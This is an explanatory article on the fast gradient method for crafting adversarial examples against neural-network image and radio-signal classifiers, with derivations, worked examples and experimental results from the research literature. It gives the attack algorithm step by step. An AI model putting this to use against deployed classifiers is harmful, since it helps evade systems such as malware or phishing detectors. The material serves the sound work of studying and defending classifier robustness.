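# The fast gradient method: attacking neural-network classifiers by linearising the loss

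## What is an adversarial example, and what is the attacker allowed to change?

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a classifier label it wrongly, though any human observer would still label it correctly. The fast gradient method is a quick way to make one. The attacker works out how the trained classifier's error measure responds to each number in the input, then shifts all of those numbers slightly, each in the direction that increases the error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the best-known version, for images. Radio engineers later applied the same idea to networks that identify signals, where the change has to be transmitted over the air to reach the network.

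### The classifier and its loss

A classifier is a function whose input x is a list of n numbers and whose output is one score per class. For instance, a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a vector of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual last steps. The network computes raw scores, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which can be read as probabilities. The classifier's label is the class with the largest probability.

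The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct class y. For classifiers of this kind the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write as

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example above the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

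Training keeps the examples fixed and differentiates this loss with respect to the network's weights, which shows which way to move each weight to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and differentiates with respect to the input. This gives the input gradient, g = ∇ₓJ(x, y), which has one component for every input number, so 784 for the small image. If the component for some pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm that applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, can compute either gradient. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fast method needs only one call to it.

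### How small is small?

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x, producing x′ = x + δ. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count x′ as adversarial if its distance from x is at most some small ε and the classifier gets it wrong. This definition relies on the assumption that changes this small never alter the true class. Papers differ on whether the classifier must have classified x correctly, which affects the reported numbers. Carlini and Wagner note that when a classifier is 80% accurate, an attacker who may pick the easiest wrong class needs no perturbation for 20% of the inputs.

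Distance is usually measured by one of the norms below. Each example is a perturbation of a three-number input that uses the full budget of 0.5.

| Norm | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any one component | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |
| ℓ2 | the straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃²) | (0.3, −0.4, 0) |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) |

A perturbation that is small in one norm can be large in another. The perturbation in the ℓ∞ row has an ℓ2 norm of 0.87 and an ℓ1 norm of 1.5, and the gap widens with the size of the input. Over 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 permits an ℓ2 norm of up to 7 and an ℓ1 norm of up to 196. The choice of norm also affects how the perturbation looks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks as a slight blurring spread over every pixel, while an ℓ1 limit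 favours large changes to a few pixels, which look like salt and pepper. For a radio transmitter, the squared ℓ2 norm is the natural quantity to limit because it is the signal's energy, which a cap P on transmit power bounds.

Other constraints come from the application. Pixel values have to stay within their range. An attacker disguising a malicious PDF can easily add objects to it, but removing one is likely to corrupt the file.

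Carlini and Wagner treat these norms as reasonable but imperfect approximations of how different two images look to a person. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attacks "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but defend them because a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. A classifier that resists such changes may still fail against a more realistic attack, so these attacks can expose failures but can't show that a classifier is secure.

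### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the attacker tries to raise the loss J(x, y) of the correct class. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and tries to lower J(x, t). The difference matters most when there are many similar classes. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a thousand categories in its standard form, and Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on it can end in dull mistakes, one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also aimed at whichever class the network thought least likely, which can turn a dog into an airplane. (Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for an attack on particular users or samples; the sense here is the more common one.)

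Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge, but may be able to query the model and read its answers. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. The fast gradient method is on the white-box side because backpropagating through a network requires its weights. An attacker without the weights can train their own network, called a surrogate model, and attack that in the hope that the perturbation also works on the target.

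*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes the popularity of white-box tests to the strength of the attacks they permit, which gives the most accurate measure of a defence. To justify assuming white-box access, Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that survives white-box attacks also survives black-box attacks, but the reverse does not follow.

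Actual criminals may not use these methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. White-box results are best read as descriptions of the classifier's worst case, and they give little indication of how often anyone will exploit it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in robots and other physical systems, also warns that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared across different ones.

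### Two ways of posing the attack

Given a norm and a goal, an attacker can ask for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the label of x + δ differs from y.

Or the attacker can fix a budget ε and do as much damage as it allows:

maximise J(x + δ, y) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The smallest-perturbation problem gives a distance for each input, and the average distance measures the classifier's robustness. The fixed-budget problem gives an error rate at a given ε, and repeating the test with larger budgets gives a curve that shows how quickly accuracy falls. Both problems are usually intractable to solve exactly, so every practical attack approximates a solution to one of them. The fast gradient method approximates a solution to the fixed-budget problem with very little computation.

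Biggio and Roli think the fixed-budget version suits security better, because an attacker who may change an input by up to ε has no reason to stop as soon as the label flips. If the input only just crosses the boundary between two classes, the defender can undo the attack by shifting the decision threshold slightly. Finding the smallest perturbation is still useful for studying how sensitive a classifier is.

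A weakness of the fixed-budget version is that it maximises the loss, whereas the attacker wants a wrong label. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that a higher loss does not guarantee misclassification. If the cross-entropy loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has more than half the probability, so the classifier chooses it. If there are ten classes and the loss exceeds log 10 (about 2.30), the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class must have more. Between those values, the label can be right or wrong.

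### From spam filters to the panda

The problem predates attacks on deep networks. Biggio and Roli date the first adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam message past a linear filter. Such a filter gives each word a fixed weight, so the spammer first changes the words with the largest weights. For some years nonlinear classifiers looked safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and they suspected that the nonlinearity itself protected it.

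The earlier attack strategy suited linear classifiers and had never really tested the nonlinear one. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013 with Šrndić and Laskov as coauthors, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) moved a sample in small steps down the gradient of the classifier's score, projecting it back whenever it went beyond a maximum distance from the original. On PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords, five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Attackers who had to train a surrogate classifier on just 100 files did only slightly worse.

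Small neural networks resisted the attack better in that experiment, but only because their score was nearly flat over large regions, where the gradient was too close to zero to guide the descent. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack could make progress again.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected that changing the label a network assigns would take visible changes to the object or its background, but found that almost invisible changes were enough. They also coined the term "adversarial examples".

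Their attack took on the targeted, smallest-perturbation problem: for a chosen wrong label t, find the δ of least ℓ2 norm that produces it while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. So they replaced it with a penalty and minimised

c‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t),

with only the pixel range as a hard constraint. The constant c sets the price of a large perturbation. If it is too high, the solution stays close to x and the label does not change; if it is too low, the label changes at the cost of a needlessly large δ. The attacker therefore solves the entire problem again and again for different values of c. Each solution comes from box-constrained L-BFGS, an algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the function and choose its next step. For a convex loss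 the procedure would be exact. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the answer is approximate.

The attack worked on every sample tried, for all the networks studied. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, it made a range of ordinary photographs come out as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise was far less effective. Handwritten digits under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 were hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly, while adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. The effect of these perturbations therefore depends much more on their direction than on their size.

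The search required a full optimisation for each image and each value of c, which Goodfellow and colleagues said made it impractical to train networks on adversarial examples. Their method, published in December 2014, drops the search. It fixes an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation, computes one input gradient and takes one step. Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation.

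The illustration that made the method famous starts with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels correctly. The attackers add a pattern that looks like coloured static and changes no colour value by more than 0.007. The result looks like the same panda to a human, but GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon with high confidence. The value 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, so the attack shifts each colour value by roughly the smallest step the file format can record. Readers can see the static only because the published figure amplifies it. This example shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The limit on the change, ε, depends on the pixel scale, so its values are not directly comparable between papers that use different scales. Kurakin and colleagues measure brightness from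 0 to 255 and use values of ε up to 16, which would be about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When the attacker cannot write to the input

All of this assumes that the attacker can set each number in the classifier's input directly, an assumption that Carlini and colleagues describe as common and often implicit. In practice, a camera, microphone or radio link often alters the perturbation before it reaches the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier, though they had not accounted for the camera. By contrast, Kim (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, reports that attacks on signal classifiers fail when the attacker ignores the radio channel in designing the perturbation.

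## How does linearising the loss pick the perturbation?

The loss is a curved function of hundreds or thousands of inputs, which makes it hard to maximise within a fixed budget. The fast gradient method replaces it with a linear function, whose maximum within the budget has a simple formula.

### The linear approximation

Very close to x, a smooth function is almost a tilted plane. The first-order Taylor expansion describes that plane:

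J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ.

Here g is the input gradient at x, and g·δ is the dot product g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. The expansion leaves out terms in the square and higher powers of δ, so halving a small perturbation cuts the approximation error to about a quarter.

The term J(x, y) does not depend on δ, so the attacker can ignore it and maximise the linearised gain, g·δ. Doubling δ doubles this gain, so it has no maximum unless a budget limits the size of δ, and the best step always uses the whole budget. The size of g does not affect the choice of step. A gradient of (0.003, −0.004, 0) leads to the same step as (3, −4, 0), because the gain from every possible step is 1,000 times smaller. If the gradient is exactly zero, every step has zero linearised gain, so the attacker has no direction to prefer.

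The loss is linearised in the input, around x, with the network's weights θ held fixed. The wording of the 2014 paper can confuse readers here, because Goodfellow and colleagues write that they "linearize the cost function around the current value of θ". Akhtar and Mian (2018) repeat the phrase in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. Expanding in θ would produce the gradient used for training, which has one component per weight and cannot be added to an image. The formula in the 2014 paper is correct, since it differentiates with respect to x.

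### The best step under each norm

Under an ℓ∞ limit, every component of δ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ one term at a time. A positive gᵢ calls for δᵢ = ε and a negative one for δᵢ = −ε, and either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The result is the fast gradient sign method,

δ = ε sign(g), with gain ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

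If a component of g is zero, changing that input has no first-order effect, and the usual convention sign(0) = 0 leaves it alone.

An ℓ2 limit makes the components compete, because a large change to one leaves less length for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality settles how to share it out: g·δ is never more than ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the same direction as g. So the best step is the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

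δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, with gain ε‖g‖₂.

An ℓ1 limit caps the total absolute change across all components at ε. Changing component i by one unit in the direction of gᵢ's sign raises the linearised loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker should put the whole change into the component with the largest |gᵢ|. This raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖∞. If several components tie for the largest |gᵢ|, any split among them does equally well.

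A single formula covers all of these. For p above 1, the ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|^p, and each p has a partner q given by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, found the best step for general p with Lagrange multipliers. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved it from Hölder's inequality, which states that g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p. The step that turns this inequality into an equality is

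δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1).

Multiplying each δᵢ by gᵢ and summing gives ε ∑|gᵢ|^q / ‖g‖_q^(q−1), which simplifies to ε‖g‖_q. This equals the upper bound, so no other step within the budget can increase the linearised loss more.

The exponent q − 1 equals 1/(p − 1), and it controls how closely the step follows the differences in size between the gradient's components. At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the step is proportional to the gradient. As p grows the exponent falls towards 0, which flattens the differences until only the signs remain. As p approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the largest component crowds out the others. (Lyu and colleagues' printed formula for p = 1 leaves out the absolute value and the sign. Taken literally, it would pick the largest positive component even when a negative one is bigger.)

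### A worked example

Suppose g = (3, −4, 0) and ε = 0.1.

| Limit | Best step | Linearised gain | Norm of g that gives the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5 | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1, 0) | 0.4 | ℓ∞: 4 |

The sign step has the largest gain here because the ℓ∞ limit is the loosest of the three at the same ε. Each step is the best one for its own limit, but rescaling it to fit another limit gives a smaller gain than that limit's best step. The sign step's ℓ2 length is 0.141, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit of 0.1. Shrinking it to that length gives (0.071, −0.071, 0), which gains 0.495, slightly less than the 0.5 of the ℓ2 step. Stretching the ℓ2 step until its largest component reaches 0.1 gives (0.075, −0.1, 0), which satisfies the ℓ∞ limit but gains 0.625, less than the 0.7 of the sign step.

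The sign step loses only 1% in the ℓ2 comparison because the two non-zero components, 3 and 4, are close in size. If all n components are non-zero, the sign step achieves a fraction ‖g‖₁/(√n ‖g‖₂) of the largest gain possible for a step of its ℓ2 length. This fraction is also the cosine of the angle between the sign step and the gradient. It is about 0.80 when the components look like draws from a normal distribution. For an image of 784 pixels in which one component is 1 and the rest are 0.001, it is about 0.06, because nearly all of the sign step's length goes to pixels that barely affect the loss. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) gives π/2, a right angle, as the largest possible angle in high dimensions.

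The best step also depends on the norm in iterative attacks, which repeat a small version of the step. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, ran seven kinds of attack on several image classifiers. Iterating the sign step was the most effective attack when they measured distance in ℓ∞, and iterating the normalised gradient was the most effective in ℓ2. The ranking was the same on every model and defence they studied.

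### The dual norm

In each row of the table, the norm applied to the gradient differs from the norm that limits the perturbation, except for ℓ2, which is its own partner. Mathematicians call the partner the dual norm and write it ‖g‖∗. It is the largest linearised gain per unit of budget, so for every limit

largest linearised gain = ε‖g‖∗.

The dual norm of the gradient therefore measures how vulnerable an input is to small perturbations. A small ℓ∞ attack of a given size raises the loss twice as much at an input with ‖g‖₁ = 7 as at one with ‖g‖₁ = 3.5. But the measure is local, because it depends only on the gradient at x.

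Finlay and colleagues used the dual norm of the loss gradient to bound how much an attack can raise the loss. If the loss never changes by more than L per unit of distance, no perturbation of size ε can raise it by more than Lε. That guarantee is strict, but L has to hold everywhere, and checking the slope at a sample of data points can only underestimate it. They also showed that if the average dual norm over the data is at most R, the average loss under attack is at most the ordinary average loss plus Rε, up to terms of order ε².

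They also checked whether the gradient norm tracks actual robustness by comparing an undefended image classifier with one they had trained to keep the norm small. The second classifier's average norm was 3.3 times smaller, and its largest observed norm was 9 times smaller. The median distance an attack needed to fool it was 5 times greater, between those two factors. The improvement is about the size the bounds suggest, though one pair of models is thin evidence for a precise law.

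### Why a power limit is an ℓ2 limit

A radio receiver turns a signal into a series of samples, each a complex number a + bi. A network takes a and b as two separate real inputs. The energy of a sample is a² + b², so the total energy of a transmitted perturbation is the sum of the squares of all its components, or ‖δ‖₂². Average power is this total divided by the duration, which is fixed once the number of samples is fixed. A cap of P on the squared norm therefore means

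‖δ‖₂ ≤ √P,

and the best step is the ℓ2 one with ε replaced by √P:

δ = √P g/‖g‖₂, with gain √P ‖g‖₂.

In the worked example, P = 0.01 permits the step (0.06, −0.08, 0). The sign step (0.1, −0.1, 0) has a squared norm of 0.02, so it would need twice the power. The linearised gain grows with the square root of the power, so doubling the gain takes four times the power. These formulas apply when the perturbation reaches the network exactly as sent. A radio channel alters the perturbation, which changes the best direction.

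### Moving away from the right class or towards a wrong one

The attacker climbs the correct class's loss in an untargeted attack and descends the target's in a targeted one, so the sign of the step changes:

| | Untargeted | Targeted at t |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ limit | δ = +ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)) | δ = −ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)) |
| ℓ2 limit | δ = +ε ∇ₓJ(x, y)/‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₂ | δ = −ε ∇ₓJ(x, t)/‖∇ₓJ(x, t)‖₂ |

The targeted step has a minus sign because lowering J(x, t) raises the probability of t. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the untargeted step as undoing the network's training. The targeted step resembles training on a false label, except that the attacker adjusts the image instead of the weights.

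Untargeted and targeted attacks also change the logits differently. As Roth and colleagues note, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector that has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. If the first class is correct in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, an untargeted attack pushes the logits in the direction (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). This lowers the correct class's logit and raises the runner-up's the most. An attack targeted at the third class pushes them in the direction (−0.67, −0.24, 0.91), which lowers the runner-up's logit as well. Backpropagation converts either direction into changes to the input. With only two classes, the two attacks choose the same step, because moving away from one class means moving towards the other.

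Lyu and colleagues computed ℓ2 steps for one randomly picked example of each handwritten digit and magnified them tenfold. The 2 lost its lower right corner and resembled a 7, the 3 gained strokes that made it an 8, and the 6 lost one part and gained another, which made it a 5. Their explanation is that the network was uncertain between two classes for these digits, so the step removed strokes typical of the correct class and added strokes typical of the other. The demonstration covers only ten images and a small network, and the perturbations were barely noticeable at normal size.

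### Clipping to the valid range

A pixel that is already white cannot become brighter. Attackers usually compute the step as if there were no such limit, then clip x + δ by setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0.

Clipping the sign step reduces the linearised loss only as much as the pixel range makes unavoidable. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, adds the condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 to the linearised ℓ∞ problem and derives the clipped sign step as its exact solution. The ℓ∞ bound limits each component separately, so each can move as far as that bound and the pixel range allow.

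Under an ℓ2 limit, clipping shortens the step and leaves some of the allowed length unused. Suppose the input is (1, 0.5, 0.5), with the same g and ε as before. The unclipped step is (0.06, −0.08, 0), but the first pixel is already at its maximum, so clipping leaves (0, −0.08, 0), which has a length of 0.08 and a gain of 0.32. The attacker could have changed the second pixel further, for a step of (0, −0.1, 0) and a gain of 0.4. In general, the attacker can use the full length by multiplying g by larger and larger factors, clipping each time, until the clipped step reaches length ε. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, clip both the sign step and the normalised gradient step to the range from 0 to 255 without this adjustment. When many pixels are near black or white, omitting it makes an ℓ2 attack somewhat weaker than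 its stated limit suggests.

### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

For one simple classifier the linear approximation picks the true worst case. Logistic regression separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with a linear score s = w·x + b, and gives the class +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The cross-entropy loss is then

J = log(1 + e^(−ys)).

The product ys, called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right. The loss always falls as the margin rises, so whichever perturbation lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. A perturbation changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is linear in δ with no approximation at all. The best ℓ∞ step is therefore

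δ = −εy sign(w),

and it lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. The fast gradient sign method finds the same step, because the input gradient here is −yw multiplied by a positive number, which the sign function discards. The argument works for other norms too, with the matching dual norm of w.

Although the step is exact, the predicted increase in loss is only approximate. Suppose the margin is 2 and ε‖w‖₁ is 4. At a margin of 2, the loss rises by only about 0.12 per unit decrease in the margin, so the linear approximation predicts an increase of 0.48. In fact, the step lowers the margin to −2, which flips the predicted label and raises the loss by 2. The loss curve is flat where the classifier is confident, and the linear approximation doesn't account for how much the curve steepens as the margin falls.

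Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use the same reasoning for linear classifiers with any decreasing convex loss. They limit the perturbation by a weighted ℓ2 norm, which lets the attacker change some components more than others. The worst case again reduces the margin by the limit times a dual norm of the weights. Their formula also places the label correctly, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues print the loss under attack as log(1 + exp(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b))), which is correct for y = +1 but makes the attack lower the loss for y = −1. The correct exponent is ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b).

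Goodfellow and colleagues tested the exact case on MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. After a sign step with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 99%. Since the step is optimal for this model, no other perturbation within the same limit would have made it misclassify the remaining 1%. The step depends on an image only through its label, so all the 3s receive the same pattern and all the 7s receive its negative. To a human eye, the pattern does not look related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

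A change of 0.25 is much larger than the 0.007 used in the panda example. The justification is that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so shifting a pixel by a quarter of the range does not turn one into the other, and people can still read the digits.

The fast gradient step is only an approximation for deep networks, and it is not exact even for linear models with more than two classes. The loss of such a linear model depends on several differences between scores, and usually no single perturbation is the worst for all of them. The gradient weights the rival classes by their current probabilities, so the step may favour the runner-up when a less likely class would be easier to reach. Lyu and colleagues found a similar obstacle in linear regression with several outputs, where finding the exact worst perturbation means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general.

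### The algorithm and its cost

To attack an input x with label y, the attacker follows these steps:

1. Run the network on x and compute the loss J(x, y), or J(x, t) for a targeted attack.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the input, with the weights fixed, to get g.
3. Convert g into δ with the formula for the chosen norm, and reverse its sign if the attack is targeted.
4. Add δ to x and clip the result to the valid range.

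Computing the perturbation takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a trivial amount of arithmetic. Lyu and colleagues estimate that perturbing every training example this way roughly doubles training time.

The attacker can try another budget without computing a new gradient, because g does not depend on ε. Apart from clipping, all the perturbed images for a given x lie on a straight line, and testing each one needs only one forward pass. Liu and colleagues searched this line for the smallest perturbation that would fool two networks at once. They scanned it in small steps instead of using binary search, because the images that fooled both networks could lie in several separate stretches. On a truly linear model, a larger step in the same direction would never undo a success.

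The attacker also has to choose which label to use in the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested a version that uses the network's predicted class instead of the true label. The attacker then doesn't need to know the true label, and whenever the network classifies the clean input correctly, the predicted class gives the same perturbation as the true label would.

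### What different papers call it

The names for these steps vary and sometimes overlap. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses "fast gradient method" (FGM) for a family covering all norms, with the sign method as its ℓ∞ member. This is the more natural usage, since every member solves the same linearised problem. But Dong, Liao and colleagues reserve FGM for the ℓ2 step in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). Liu and colleagues and *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) call that step "fast gradient" (FG) and shorten the sign method to FGS. Kurakin and colleagues call the ℓ2 step "fast grad. L2", while Chan's lecture labels it a version of FGSM even though it contains no sign function.

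Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, introduced the "fast gradient value" method, which multiplies the raw gradient by a chosen factor. The resulting perturbation has the same direction as the ℓ2 step, but its length depends on the size of the gradient unless the attacker adjusts the factor for each image. They observed that sign perturbations cover almost the whole image, including the background, while raw-gradient perturbations concentrate on fewer pixels and damage the image's structure less.

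| Formula | Result for g = (3, −4, 0), ε = 0.1 | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| ε sign(g) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | FGSM, FGS |
| ε g/‖g‖₂ | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | FGM, FG, fast gradient L2, ℓ2 FGSM |
| c g, for a chosen factor c | any multiple of (3, −4, 0) | fast gradient value, FGV |
| ε g/‖g‖∞ | (0.075, −0.1, 0) | fast gradient L∞ |

The name "fast gradient L∞", also from Kurakin and colleagues, is the easiest to misread. This method divides the gradient by its largest component, so the perturbation stays within the ℓ∞ limit, but only its largest component reaches that limit. It is the stretched ℓ2 step from the worked example, which has a gain of 0.625, compared with 0.7 for the sign method. Steps with the same ε can also differ greatly in length. On a 784-pixel image, a sign step with no zero components is 28 times as long as an ℓ2 step with the same ε.

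## Why can so small a change alter the classifier's answer?

The fast gradient method finds the best direction for a small step, but its formula does not explain why a small step is enough. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in pockets so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though there is a pocket close to every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a real number picked at random is almost never rational. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes such a classifier, which labels irrational numbers by their sign and rational numbers by the opposite of their sign. It passes any random test but still has errors right beside every input.

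The analogy does not explain why training would produce such a function. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks made it possible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear.

### Many small changes in the same direction

The sign step shifts a linear score w·x by ε‖w‖₁, as in logistic regression. If the n weights have an average size of m, this shift equals

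εmn.

The limit ε applies to each input separately and does not tighten as the number of inputs grows, so each new input adds to the shift.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear score gives each number a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker changes each number by 0.007, the ε from the panda example. Each change shifts the score by only 0.00007. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total shift is 150,528 × 0.00007, or about 10.5. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically √150,528 × 0.00007, or about 0.03. If the score is the difference between two logits, the aligned changes multiply the ratio of the two classes' probabilities by about 36,000, while the random ones alter it by about 3%.

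Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography". A linear model responds to whichever signal best matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

Although deep networks are nonlinear, engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends, usually operate in their straighter middle range. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected that a perturbation designed for a linear model would also cause errors in deep networks.

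### The attacks of 2014

To test this, they took one sign step from each test image and counted the errors. They used the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 values had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so an ε of 0.1 there is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
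|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear, no hidden layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes would give an error rate of 90%, so the attack makes the deep networks about as inaccurate as guessing, while they still assign their answers probabilities close to 100%.

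These error rates show that a linear step works, but they don't prove that the network is close to linear, because a step uphill can also raise the loss on a curved surface. More direct evidence, though from only one image of a 4, comes from a plot of the maxout network's ten logits as the perturbation grows along the sign direction. The logits follow nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persist over wide ranges of ε. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, the label would instead switch back and forth between right and wrong.

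The team also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores depend on the distance between the input and a learned centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. When tested on 10,000 images of random noise, the maxout network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them, while the RBF network never did. Linear scores keep growing as the input moves away from the training data, whereas RBF scores shrink. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and when the team tried to train deeper versions that resisted attack, those networks had high error on the training set.

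Three further experiments tested rival ideas. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted one member. This suggests that adversarial examples don't come from the quirks of individual networks, which averaging should remove. A generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of attacked ones. Training a maxout network on images with random noise of size ε gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. In high dimensions, a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the noise seldom shifts training images in the harmful direction.

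### Why different networks make the same mistake

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, and the two networks often give the same wrong label. To measure this, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep maxout network on MNIST and gave the images that fooled it to a softmax regression model and a shallow RBF network. Softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network for 54.6% of these images, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%.

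Those percentages depend both on whether the second model errs at all and on which wrong digit it then picks. Among the images that both models got wrong, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Dividing the earlier percentages by these shows that the attack fooled softmax regression on about 65% of the images and the RBF network on about 29%.

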